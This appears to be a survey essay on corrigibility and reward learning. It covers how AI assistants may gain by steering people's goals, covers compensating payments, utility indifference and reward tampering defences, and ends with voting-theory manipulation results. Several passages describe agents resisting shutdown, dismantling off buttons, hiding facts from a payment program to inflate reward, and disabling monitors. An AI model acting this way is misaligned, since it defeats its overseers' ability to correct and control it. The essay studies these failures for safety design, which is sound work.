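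An assistant's gain from bringing about hypothesis 1 has two parts:

B(1) − B(q) = [q · B(1) + (1 − q) · B(0) − B(q)] + (1 − q) · [B(1) − B(0)]

The first bracket is the gap between the line and the curve, which is the gain from settling which hypothesis applies at the existing odds. The rest is the gain from favouring hypothesis 1. The next table gives the gap at even odds and the full difference between the two best values.

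| Scale | Best value at even odds | Average best value once settled | Gain from settling by a fair coin | Gain from hypothesis 1 instead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Range | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.21 | 1.51 | 1.30 | 0.33 |
| Borda | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

An assistant can therefore be indifferent to *which* hypothesis ends up counting without being indifferent to *whether* one does. Range scaling and strict Borda scores provide only the first kind of indifference. Under variance scaling, the assistant gains about four times as much from settling on one hypothesis as from choosing which one, so correcting the zero points would remove only the smaller gain.

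### Why no scale can flatten the curve

This calculation tests whether a different choice of units and zero points could also remove the gap. *Rigged reward learning* states that the curve is always convex, meaning that it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, and that an agent has no incentive to bias its learning if the curve is a horizontal line. The following argument shows when a convex curve can be horizontal.

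Suppose there are k hypotheses with probabilities p = (p₁, …, p_k), and let Rᵢ(a) be the value of plan a under hypothesis i after any normalization. The most the assistant can expect without learning more is

B(p) = maxₐ Σᵢ pᵢ · Rᵢ(a)

Take two sets of probabilities, p and p′, and a mixture of them, λp + (1 − λ)p′, where λ is between 0 and 1. Let a be a best plan at the mixture. Its expected value there is λ times its value at p plus (1 − λ) times its value at p′. Those values are at most B(p) and B(p′), since B is the best that any plan can achieve. Therefore

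B(λp + (1 − λ)p′) ≤ λB(p) + (1 − λ)B(p′)

which is the definition of a convex function.

Now suppose B has the same value c everywhere. When one hypothesis is certain, the best plan under it is worth c, so no plan is worth more than c under any hypothesis. Let a be a best plan at a point where every hypothesis has positive probability. Its expected value is c, which is a weighted average of its values under each hypothesis, all at most c. Since every weight is positive, the average can equal c only if each value equals c, so a is a best plan under every hypothesis.

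Multiplying a reward function by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which plans are best under a hypothesis. If no single plan is best under every hypothesis, then no choice of units and zero points makes B constant. If one plan is best under every hypothesis, B can be made constant by giving that plan the same score under each. The proof also covers policies that respond to later evidence, as long as each hypothesis fixes the probability of every observation under a given policy, because the expected value of such a policy is still a weighted average over the hypotheses.

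The condition for a constant B is the opposite of what Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. Normalization can therefore remove every incentive to change the probabilities only if all the person's possible selves would already accept the same policy. Even then the zero points matter, because an assistant scored at each step by the person's current reward function may depart from a policy that is optimal under all the person's possible reward functions, as Carroll and colleagues note.

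The size of the gap is easier to see when it is written in terms of what the assistant gives up. If Mᵢ is the best value under hypothesis i, the gap is

Σᵢ pᵢ · Mᵢ − B(p) = minₐ Σᵢ pᵢ · (Mᵢ − Rᵢ(a))

Each term in brackets is the regret of plan a under hypothesis i, which is how far the plan falls short of the best plan under that hypothesis. Adding a constant to a reward function changes Mᵢ and Rᵢ(a) by the same amount, so the choice of zero point doesn't affect the gap. The choice of units does, but shrinking them has a drawback.

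Suppose that after range scaling we multiply all values under hypothesis 2 by 0.01. Following w now has a regret of 0 under hypothesis 1 and 0.01 under hypothesis 2, so at even odds the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.005. The assistant then gains almost nothing by settling the person's mind, but it also follows w unless the probability of hypothesis 1 is below about 1%. This scaling removes the incentive only to the extent that it makes the assistant disregard one of the things the person may want.

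Compromise goals create a further difficulty. Suppose the person decides to care about both goals equally instead of choosing between them. For an assistant that will learn nothing more, this is equivalent to even odds on the two goals, as *Probabilities weights sums pretty much the same for reward* points out. But the compromise is now a separate hypothesis, so range scaling stretches its rewards to run from 0 to 1. The rewards for plans w and z rise from 0.5 to 1, while the reward for y becomes 0.5 and the reward for x becomes 0.

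The assistant would follow w or z both before and after the person decides, yet its score doubles. It can gain 0.5 by getting the person to call their indecision a compromise, without doing anything different for them. Normalizing the average again after each change in the probabilities would keep the best value at 1 and prevent this, but the assistant would then gain nothing from an honest answer either.

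### Informing and persuading

A designer shouldn't want to remove the gap altogether, because it also gives the assistant a reason to ask honest questions. One reason Arbital gives for combining learning with acting is that AI systems should ask their users when they are uncertain. On the range scale at even odds, an assistant will give up to 0.5 for a reliable answer. If its best value were the same at all probabilities, it would give up nothing, even for an answer that would save the person from a plan they hate.

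The assistant will give up just as much to produce an answer as to learn one. It could ask someone who already has a goal, flip a coin to decide which goal to instil in someone who has none, or talk someone out of hypothesis 1 and into hypothesis 2. In each case, if the learning process treats the final answer as correct, the assistant ends up certain of one hypothesis and scores 1. The units and zero points are the same in all three cases, so they can't be used to distinguish informing from persuading.

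A note in *Why we want unbiased learning processes* shows how similar asking about a person's goal and picking it at random can look. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 under both hypotheses, while serving either one scores 1 under that hypothesis and −2 under the other. If the hypotheses are equally likely, an assistant that asks which is true and then serves the answer will serve each half the time. Scored under a single hypothesis, whatever the answer, its actions average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, which is worse than doing nothing. Asking is still right, because the assistant gets −2 only under a hypothesis that has turned out to be false. Picking the person's goal at random gives the same averages and the same score under the function that ends up counting, but in that case no hypothesis was false until the assistant acted.

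In an assistance game, a coin flip would be worth nothing, because it carries no information about a goal that is already fixed. An honest question would still be worth up to 0.5.

The timing of the answer also matters. Suppose the person will announce their goal whatever the assistant does, before it has to commit to a plan, and the assistant loses no reward by waiting. The policy of waiting and then following the announcement gets 1 under both hypotheses. Since this policy is best under every hypothesis, the proof above shows that the assistant's best value is the same at all probabilities. It has no reason to settle the matter early, although it would also give up no reward to hear the answer sooner. The robot with the switch had such a reason only because it lost an hour of work by waiting. Making honest answers early and easy to get can therefore remove an incentive that no scale can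 remove. This won't help if the assistant can shape the announcement and one answer is slightly easier to act on.

### The cost of steering

When steering loses some reward, equal best values can be enough to prevent it, as Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob shows. With their original numbers, an assistant that scored each step by Bob's ratings at that step gained by converting him. Range scaling over the two actions gives the present Bob 1 for being left alone and 0 for conspiracy theories, and it gives the converted Bob 1 for conspiracy theories. Over three steps, leaving him alone is worth 3, and converting him is worth 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The assistant never makes up the point it lost at the first step, however far ahead it plans. Their theorem that influence is eventually worthwhile doesn't apply here, because the average reward is no higher after the switch.

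The result changes if the assistant doesn't know which Bob it is dealing with. At even odds, showing him conspiracy theories and leaving him alone each have an expected reward of 0.5 per step. Suppose the assistant can spend one step getting him to commit to either view, and gets no reward on that step. Over H steps, it gets H − 1 if it does this and H/2 if it doesn't, so getting him to commit is better whenever H is greater than 2. A long-lived assistant will therefore give up a lot of immediate reward to get a definite answer.

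The number of steps each change takes can also determine which way the assistant steers Bob. If converting him takes one step and talking him out of conspiracy theories takes two, the assistant gets H − 1 from the first and H − 2 from the second. The best values are equal, so it picks the view that is easier to talk him into. Even after range scaling removes the preference for goals that are easy to satisfy, the assistant still prefers goals that are easy to instil.

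A shorter planning horizon isn't a reliable remedy. Carroll and colleagues agree that it rules out influence that takes many steps or is slow to produce a net gain in reward, but it also leaves out harms that arrive late. In their example, clickbait earns a recommender system a high reward at once but makes the user distrust later recommendations. A system that plans one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

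### Nearly flat hypotheses

Range scaling stretches even small preferences to fill the scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the best and worst plans differ by ten hours of the person's time under hypothesis 1 and by six minutes under hypothesis 2. After range scaling over the plans, an hour of the person's time is worth 0.1 under hypothesis 1 and 10 under hypothesis 2.

If persuading the person either way takes an hour, the assistant gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 from steering towards hypothesis 1 and 1 − 10 = −9 from steering towards hypothesis 2. The person loses the same hour in both cases, but the assistant now has a strong reason to favour hypothesis 1. Including the wasted hour in the option set widens the range of hypothesis 2 from 0.1 to 1.1 hours. This reduces the penalty for the hour to below 1, but the plans then differ by only 0.09 under hypothesis 2, so that hypothesis has little influence on the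 choice between them.

A flat reward function gives every plan the same value, so it describes a person who is content with anything. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* excludes such functions because no policy can change their expected value. This is reasonable while the probabilities of the candidate functions are fixed, but an assistant that can steer may be able to make the person content with anything. It then receives the constant value that the flat function assigns, which range scaling can't determine.

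Every plan is both the best and the worst under this hypothesis, so the right score could be either 1 or 0. If the score is 0, the assistant has a reason to keep the person from becoming content. If it is 1, the assistant gains as much by making an undecided person content as by getting them to choose. Alice's assistant, which soothed her worries instead of helping her eat well, had found roughly this sort of goal.

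### When a plan is lost

The best values in the four-plan example are equal only while plans w and z are both available. Suppose w becomes impossible before the person has settled. The best remaining plan under hypothesis 1 is x, which scores 0.29 on the original range scale, while z still scores 1 under hypothesis 2. The assistant now gains 0.71 by bringing about hypothesis 2. Fixed Borda scores have the same problem, with best values of 1 under hypothesis 1 and 3 under hypothesis 2.

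The loss can also give the assistant a reason not to ask an honest question. At even odds, the assistant can still get 0.5 by following z without asking. If it can predict that the person would choose hypothesis 1, it does better by not asking, because asking would reduce its score to 0.29. Recomputing the range over the remaining plans would make the best values equal again, but resetting a scale as events unfold creates other incentives.

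Allowing for the loss in advance is not enough. Suppose the assistant knows from the start that w will be available with probability 1/2, and a designer computes the range over complete policies, which specify what to do in either case. Under hypothesis 1, the best policy is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4 and the worst is worth −5, so the range is 9. Under hypothesis 2, the best is worth 3 and the worst is worth 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × (−1) = −2, so the range is 5.

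| What happens to plan w | Best value under hypothesis 1 | Best value under hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 1.56 | 1 |
| Not available | 0.44 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The assistant is indifferent between the hypotheses at the start, as the designer intended. But if it can wait to see whether w is available before it steers, it can bring about hypothesis 1 when w is available and hypothesis 2 when it isn't, for an average of 1.28, a gain of 0.28. Like the chess player with the switch, it profits by matching the goal to the circumstances.

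## Compensating payments and other repairs

A scale fixed in advance can't keep the best attainable values equal once plans start to become unavailable, but a designer can instead adjust the rewards as events unfold. This work began with the question of how to keep an AI from interfering with its own off switch. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. An AI that foresees this would first take control of the explosives. Armstrong suggests making the AI value its destruction exactly as much as its survival, so that it has no reason to interfere with them.

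Nobody has to understand the AI's utility function u to do this. The detonator's signal passes through a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that nearly always lets it through and very rarely blocks it. For each course of events up to that point, let U₁ be the AI's expected utility if the signal gets through and U₀ its expected utility if the signal fails. Every world in which the signal gets through then has the new utility

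v = u − U₁ + U₀

and all other worlds keep u. The average of v is U₀ in both cases, so the AI gains nothing by changing the odds. The chance of failure has to stay above zero. Otherwise U₀ is an average over worlds that can't occur, and the calculation may divide zero by zero.

### Paying for a change of goal

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extends the idea from explosions to changes of goal. He first looks for a learning rule that needs no payments. Suppose an agent thinks that cake and death are equally likely to be the right goal. Before it acts, it will find out which is easier, and it can then make three of the easy one or one of the hard one. It expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from making the easy one. If a reliable person is about to tell it that the right goal is the hard one, it expects only 1 from listening, so it avoids the person. Keeping each goal's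 expected probability fixed doesn't prevent this, because that probability is 1/2 whether the agent listens or not. Armstrong therefore proposes a stricter rule, under which no action may change the expected probability of a goal given any fact about the world. This would also stop an assistant from waiting to see whether plan w is available and then steering accordingly. But Armstrong doesn't know how to build such an agent, so he turns to payments.

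Let V*(R, h) be the best attainable value under R after history h. When the goal changes from R to R′, the agent receives the payment

C(h) = V*(R, h) − V*(R′, h)

If the agent then pursues R′ as well as it can, its expected score, including the payment C(h), is V*(R′, h) + C(h) = V*(R, h), the same as without the change. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove that before the change the agent acts as if R will last forever, because its expected score depends only on V*(R, h). They also prove that after the change the agent maximizes R′, because no action can alter the payment.

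In one example, a robot works first at the entrance to a concert and later at the bar. At the entrance it is supposed to give wristbands to people old enough to drink, and at the bar it earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Staff check one visitor in a hundred and penalize the robot for mistakes. The robot expects about 0.50 per visitor if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody. A payment between the two jobs cancels whatever the extra wristbands would earn at the bar, so the robot goes back to giving them only to people who look old enough.

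The payment is a constant added to R′, so it amounts to choosing a new zero point for R′ at the moment of the change. In the four-plan example, an assistant that moves from hypothesis 2 to hypothesis 1 receives 3 − 9 = −6, and its best score stays at 3. Setting each hypothesis's best plan to zero had the same effect as long as all four plans were available. The payment repeats that adjustment after every history, using only the plans still open. The hypotheses don't need a common unit. If we multiply hypothesis 1 by ten, its best value becomes 90 and the payment becomes −87, so the total is still 3.

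Payments also remove the gain from settling an undecided person, which no fixed scale could do. On the range scale, the payment takes away the 0.5 that the assistant would gain when the person settles. It does this however the person settles, so the assistant also won't give up anything to get an honest answer. Armstrong accepts that his method provides only indifference. A designer could add a preference for learning. The assistant would then no longer be exactly indifferent, but the designer could estimate the size of the change.

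### The price of resetting the scale

Suppose the person now holds hypothesis 2 and will switch to hypothesis 1 tomorrow whatever the assistant does. Plan w is the worst plan under hypothesis 2 and the best under hypothesis 1. The assistant can keep w available, destroy it, or sell the materials w requires for a gain of 0.1 that counts only under hypothesis 2.

| What the assistant does with w | Best value under hypothesis 2 | Best value under hypothesis 1 | Payment at the switch | Total score |
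|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 3 | 9 | −6 | 3 |
| Destroys it | 3 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Sells it | 3.1 | −1 | 4.1 | 3.1 |

The assistant sells w. This lowers the best available plan from 9 to −1 by the standard the person will hold tomorrow, but a larger payment fully compensates the assistant for the loss. Recomputing the range over the remaining plans has the same fault, because the best remaining plan always scores 1. On a fixed range scale, an assistant that foresaw the switch would have given up as much as 0.71 to keep w.

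Armstrong acknowledges that the agent will sacrifice anything it may later value for a tiny gain now. He calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it, but adds that it may still be undesirable.

Uncertainty about the person's goal protects w only in some cases. With the original numbers and even odds, w is the best plan, so an assistant scored by the average of the two functions will protect it. On the range scale, w and z tie, so the assistant can lose either one without lowering its score. An assistant that expected to learn the person's goal in time and received no payments would have a reason to keep both.

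A small change to the payment makes the assistant care somewhat about the future again. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would lose nothing by deleting the payment rule from its own program. To make the rule more stable, they suggest subtracting only (1 − ε) times the new function's value, for some small positive ε. With ε = 0.01, the assistant's total after the switch is 3 + 0.01 × 9 = 3.09 if it keeps w and 3 + 0.01 × (−1) = 2.99 if it destroys w. Because the assistant now has a share in the new function's value, it will give up almost 0.1 to protect w. For the same reason, it gains 0.09 by causing the switch if it can influence whether the person switches.

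### Faults and replies

An agent that gains nothing from a switch has no reason to keep the switch working. Armstrong warned that an indifferent AI might dismantle its off button for raw materials. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set a more demanding aim. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, and they conclude that no proposal had yet met all their requirements. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, note that an indifferent agent needn't preserve equipment it uses only during shutdown, make sure people give it the right instruction, or avoid creating other agents that resist correction.

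*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent with a correction term that still has reason to protect its reward function. As long as someone might press the button, it has reason to protect even the part of the function that applies only after the press. The agent also avoids building successors whose reward functions would lead them to act differently.

Another repair is causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Taylor's 2016 work. The agent evaluates its plans as though something it can't control determines the instruction. It therefore prepares for every instruction without trying to influence which one it gets. In the four-plan example on the range scale, suppose an outside event will set the goal to one of the two hypotheses, with equal probability, before the assistant commits to a plan. The assistant expects 1 if w is available and (0.29 + 1)/2 =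 0.64 if it isn't, so it will give up as much as 0.36 to keep w available.

An assistant that prepares for several goals needs the common scale again, because protecting w may use up something that matters under hypothesis 2, and the assistant has to compare that loss with the gain under hypothesis 1. Payments avoid this comparison because the assistant ignores the later goal under them. Causal indifference also gives the assistant no reason to inform the person properly before the instruction comes.

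The timing of a payment matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive scheme in which shutting down pays what the agent would expect to earn once it has reached the button. The agent may still take a route around the button, or turn itself into an agent without a button, because the payment doesn't cover what it loses by going to the button. The suggested remedy is to pay what the agent would expect to earn if it avoided shutdown.

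Subtracting the new function's value creates a further risk. A LessWrong page, also called *Utility indifference*, considers this version flawed because of an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*. It warns against ever putting a minus sign in front of a utility function. The four plans show one way this can go wrong. Suppose a separate program computes the payment, and the assistant hides from it that w is available. The program pays 4, as though x were the best plan under hypothesis 1. The assistant then follows w and ends with 9 + 4 = 13 instead of 3. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the payment use the agent's own estimates, so people have to trust those estimates.

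### Several changes and several agents

People will probably need to correct an agent's goal more than once. *Indifference* (Armstrong 2019, with Henrik Åslund) extends the payment to cover a possible change at every time step, and to several agents at once. With one agent, each payment cancels the effect of the latest change, so the agent always expects as much reward as it would get if its current goal never changed again.

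With several agents, compensating each one for changes to its own reward isn't enough. In Armstrong's example, two self-driving cars train on an icy track for a race in the tropics. When a car skids, its controller brakes it remotely, sets its reward for winning to zero and compensates it, so that it doesn't learn to avoid ice. This leaves Car 1 indifferent to the ice, but Car 2 learns to force Car 1 onto it, because that raises Car 2's chance of winning from 40% to 100%.

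Making every agent's payment depend on changes to any agent's goal solves the problem. When the controller brakes Car 1, that car's expected reward falls from 0.6 to 0, so the car receives 0.6. Car 2's expected reward rises from 0.4 to 1, so Car 2 loses 0.6. Neither car now gains by making the other skid.

In the comments, the researcher David Manheim asks how designers would notice such tactics when they are less obvious than in this example. Armstrong replies that ordinary indifference does what it was built to do, and that designers who want indifference between agents have to build it in separately. Manheim later calls the new payments a step in the right direction, but objects that they depend on the designer solving several hard problems, namely knowing about all the agents, predicting how each would reason in situations that never arise, and settling what optimal behaviour means when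 the agents affect one another. He adds that an agent that joins later could break the others' indifference.

### Correcting what the agent learns

Compensating payments change the reward the assistant receives from the learning process without changing the process itself. Armstrong and colleagues give two ways to repair the process, both using a default policy that the designer chooses.

The algebraic repair makes a process unriggable by adding a correction to the functions it learns. Let e(h) be the expected reward function after history h if the agent follows the default policy from then on. For the corrected process, call it e′(h). After each action a, the repair adds

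T(h, a) = e′(h) − Σ_o P(o | h, a) · e(h, a, o)

where the sum runs over the observations o that may follow. T is itself a reward function. It makes up the difference between what the agent expected to learn before the action and what it expects to learn after it, so no action can shift the average.

Suppose that action a always leads the agent to learn R, while action a′ leads it to learn R or R′ with equal probability. If a is the default, the expected function should be R. Taking a′ would make it ½R + ½R′, so the correction is ½R − ½R′. The agent that takes a′ then learns one of two new functions:

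- R becomes 3/2 R − 1/2 R′
- R′ becomes 1/2 R + 1/2 R′

Their average is R, as required, but no one proposed either function. The first rewards the agent for lowering R′. For example, a plan that leaves R unchanged but lowers R′ by 2 points earns the agent 1 point.

The other function can override the person's answer. In the four-plan example with the original numbers, let R be hypothesis 1 and R′ hypothesis 2. If the person answers "hypothesis 2", the assistant maximizes the average of the two and so follows w, the plan the person has just ranked last. On the range scale, w and z would tie. The repair therefore depends on the units of the functions it mixes, and it also needs a correct model of how likely each answer is. It makes the process only unriggable, so an agent can still match its goal to the circumstances, as the chess player did.

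### What the person would have said

The counterfactual repair makes the process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with the example of a reward function written in an envelope. If an agent has to maximize the function that someone put there an hour ago, it can't affect which function that is. If it has to maximize the one that will be there in an hour, it can write its own. If it has to maximize the one that *would* have been there in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still put a message in the envelope, but the agent can't learn from that message what would otherwise have been there.

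For a default policy π₀ and an environment μ, the repaired process assigns each reward function the probability

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h)

This repair uses what the original process would have learned if the agent had followed the default policy in the environment. That result is a fact about the environment, so the agent's real actions can give it evidence about the result but can't change it. In the career story, if the default is to ask the mother, the right career is whatever she would say. A child who already knows her answer doesn't need to ask her, and gains nothing by asking the father.

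A common scale could only change how much the assistant gained from steering. Under the counterfactual rule, talking a person out of hypothesis 1 leaves the scoring function unchanged, so the assistant gains nothing by it. Flipping a coin to choose a goal for an undecided person gains nothing either. An honest question still has value if it reveals what the person would have said, and so does plan w if the person might have wanted it. The assistant still needs a common scale to weigh w against other things, but the scale no longer gives it a reason to steer.

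These advantages depend on the default policy, which doesn't have to be a good policy to follow. For the concert robot, Armstrong and O'Rourke use the policy of checking every visitor's ID. Following it would earn the robot −1 per visitor, but the policy defines who should have a wristband. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

The repair also requires precise definitions. If the agent has to ask a parent, designers must define "asking" and "parent". Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal beforehand. The agent may also ignore a person's real change of mind. The natural-shifts objective of Carroll and colleagues, which uses doing nothing as its default, has a similar weakness.

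Armstrong and O'Rourke offer another method for cases where people need real control. The robot's reward for serving drinks counts only for the one visitor in a hundred whose ID the staff check. Because the robot can't predict or affect whom they will check, it treats every visitor as though the staff will check their ID.

### Protecting the source of reward

Everitt and colleagues analyse similar methods as defences against reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. In their example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds on a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. Visiting the user corrects the function. Stepping on one special tile reverses the sign of the reward for rocks, and stepping on another does the same for diamonds.

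| What the agent optimizes | What it does |
|---|---|
| The reward it receives at each step | Makes both signs positive, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Its present function, allowing for later changes of goal | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Its present function, ignoring later changes of goal | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and collects diamonds |
| The user's intended function, which it infers from evidence | Visits the user at once, then collects diamonds |
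| The function a safe default policy would have led to | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

An agent that ignores later changes to its goal behaves like one that receives compensating payments, since both plan as if the present goal will last. The agent that ignores changes would also sell plan w. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that Armstrong had shown this kind of ignorance to be equivalent, in a certain sense, to indifference. Everitt and colleagues consider it an advantage that the last two designs can plan for several possible goals, which may make them more careful about side effects.

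However, agents built on those designs may seek information too aggressively. One could forcefully interrogate the user to find out what they want. It might also ignore a genuine correction, either because it judges the correction uninformative or because the default policy wouldn't have led to it. The designer of an agent that infers the user's goal must specify how evidence relates to goals, because the agent never observes the true goal and so can't learn the relationship from data. An agent with the counterfactual design can learn how the user's corrections work, provided they work the same way under the default policy as in reality.

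Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The agent learns in a way it can't influence, but plans as though nobody will ever change its learning process. If that process goes wrong, the user can replace it without the agent resisting.

Their guarantees depend on conditions that real systems may not meet. For example, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

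### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly returned to the off switch. The philosopher Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates his theorem that, under certain conditions, an agent will prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without it, and will cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with it. A payment that is slightly too large or too small therefore gives the agent a reason to interfere. One condition is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button. Some responses the paper considers reject this condition.

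*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function, added up over time, can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria across a broad class of problems. In these problems, the agent can replace all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary reward. The result counts against payments that are just added to the reward stream. It is less of a problem for agents that judge the future by their present reward function, since they don't value the constant.

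*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game. A shutdown command works like an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task. With non-Archimedean utilities, one consideration can outweigh any amount of another, so the two have no exchange rate.

The closest successor to the compensating payment comes from Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*. It starts by letting the agent refuse any update to its goal at no cost, so that it has no reason to spend effort on preventing updates in other ways. It then scores each action separately by the formula

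score = Q(action, refusing updates) + δ if the agent accepts updates

Here Q is the total reward the agent predicts under its present goal if it takes the action and refuses updates, and δ is a small bonus. Accepting an update no longer lowers the agent's score, because the score is calculated as if the agent had refused it. The bonus makes accepting strictly better than refusing.

Suppose a robot has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off its route would disable the request. Going straight to the target has the highest Q, because a robot that can refuse the request without penalty gains nothing from a detour to the button. The bonus makes it go straight and accept any request. Hudson proves that the transformed goal does not lower performance before an update arrives, and in tests with language models it reduced attempts to disable a monitor from 73% to 1%.

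This formula doesn't include the new goal's value, so nobody has to estimate or subtract it. But that omission also means the agent has no more reason to protect plan w than it had under compensating payments. Hudson suggests combining the method with separate incentives for caution, since an agent that accepts every update may still do serious damage before anyone can request one.

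## Impossibility theorems and misreporting

Compensating payments and their successors deal with an assistant that might tamper with its own goal, but they assume that people tell the assistant what they really want. People who share an assistant often want different things, and someone who understands how it weighs their wishes may get a better result by overstating some of their own. Economists and voting theorists have proved that almost every rule for combining preferences can be exploited in this way or has a related fault.

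### From rankings to strengths of preference

Arrow's 1951 theorem is about rules that combine everyone's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for society. The rule must accept any combination of rankings, and it must rank x above y if everyone does. Its order of x and y may depend only on how each person orders those two, which is the independence condition that Maskin weakens. Arrow proved that every rule that meets these conditions is a dictatorship, in which society ranks x above y whenever one particular person does.

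The proof starts with a group G such that society ranks x above y whenever everyone in G does and everyone else disagrees. Let G rank x, y, z, while everyone else puts y above both x and z. Society puts x above y because G does, and y above z because everyone does, so it puts x above z. The people outside G could have ordered x and z either way, so G decides that pair too, and by similar steps every other pair. Next, split G in two. One part ranks x, y, z, the other ranks y, z, x, and everyone outside G ranks z, x, y. Society must put y above z because all of G does. If it also puts x above z, it agrees with the first part alone. If it doesn't, it must put y above x, as only the second part does. So one of the two parts decides every pair by itself, and repeating the split eventually leaves a single person who does.

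The Borda rule works on rankings and has no dictator, so it can escape the theorem only by breaking the independence condition. Range and variance scaling use numbers, which Arrow excluded. The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that allowing numbers wouldn't avoid the impossibility. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved this for continuous rules, where small changes in people's utilities make only small changes in society's. They also showed that the conjecture fails without continuity.

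Numbers help so little because a utility function over only two options contains no information about strength of preference, since it can always be rescaled to give the better option 1 and the worse 0. If society's ranking of x and y may depend only on people's utilities for those two options, it can depend only on who prefers which, and Arrow's argument applies again. Range and variance scaling avoid dictatorship by letting other options affect the comparison, as when plan v, which nobody would choose, broke the tie between w and z. They are also discontinuous at one point, where a person is indifferent between all the options and their utilities have no spread to rescale.

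If we could compare people's utilities directly, there would be no impossibility. The five assumptions in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, like Harsanyi's, lead to a weighted sum of people's utilities, and finding the weights requires comparisons between people. Letting each person's unit depend on everybody's utilities, as some bargaining solutions do, doesn't remove the impossibility. Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that if a normalization has no dictator and never picks a result that everyone could improve on, it depends on irrelevant options and can be manipulated by lying.

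### One exaggeration on three scales

Suppose A and B share an assistant that can carry out one of three plans. A's wishes have weight 0.55 and B's have weight 0.45. The totals in the table are weighted sums of the scaled values, and the variance-scaled values are centred on zero.

| | A's favourite | Middle plan | B's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's true values | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B's true values | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
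| Range total, both truthful | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Range total if A reports 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Variance total, both truthful | 0.02 | 0.23 | −0.25 |
| Variance total if A reports 1, 0, 0 | 0.17 | −0.25 | 0.08 |

On both scales, the middle plan wins if A and B tell the truth, but A's favourite wins if A pretends that the middle plan is worthless. The lie raises A's result from 0.6 to 1 and lowers B's from 0.7 to 0.

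Variance scaling partly offsets the lie, because the lie increases the spread of A's report and the rule then shrinks it. The scaled gap between A's favourite and the middle plan grows from 0.97 to 2.12, but the gap between A's favourite and B's favourite falls from 2.43 to 2.12. With a weight of 0.55, A still benefits from lying. If A's weight were 0.52 and B's 0.48, the middle plan would still win when both told the truth, but the same lie would make B's favourite win, with a score of 0.13 to 0.09 for A's favourite. On the range scale, the lie doesn't reduce the gap between the two favourites, and it works whenever A has more than half the weight.

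Under the Borda rule, B is the one with a reason to lie. Truthful rankings give A's favourite 0.2, the middle plan 0 and B's favourite −0.2, so A's favourite wins. If B ranks the middle plan first and their own favourite second, the middle plan scores 0.9 and wins. A can prevent this by ranking the middle plan last, below B's favourite. But if A does this and B is honest, B's favourite wins with 0.9, A's worst result.

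With more voters, this kind of guesswork can produce the outcome everyone likes least. *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems* (Smith, 2005) describes three equal camps, each with its own candidate, and a fourth candidate whom everyone considers the worst. Each voter ranks the fourth candidate second in order to hurt their favorite's two serious rivals. If the four places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, the fourth candidate wins with an average of 2 points, while the other three average 1.33 each.

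### Rules that nobody can manipulate

A rule is manipulable if someone can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that a rule is either manipulable or a dictatorship if it can select any of three or more options, involves no randomness and accepts all preferences. Gibbard's version also covers systems in which voters grade the options instead of ranking them (Electowiki, *Gibbard's theorem*), so it applies to range and variance scaling as well as to the Borda rule.

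The theorem can be derived from Arrow's. Given a rule that nobody can manipulate, we can build a ranking for society. To compare x and y, we move both to the top of everyone's ranking, keep each person's order of the two, and see which one the rule selects. If moving a third option further down could change the winner, someone would gain by making the move or by refusing to make it, so the rule would be manipulable. Society's order of x and y therefore depends only on people's orders of x and y. The constructed ranking satisfies Arrow's conditions, so it has a dictator, who is also a dictator for the original rule.

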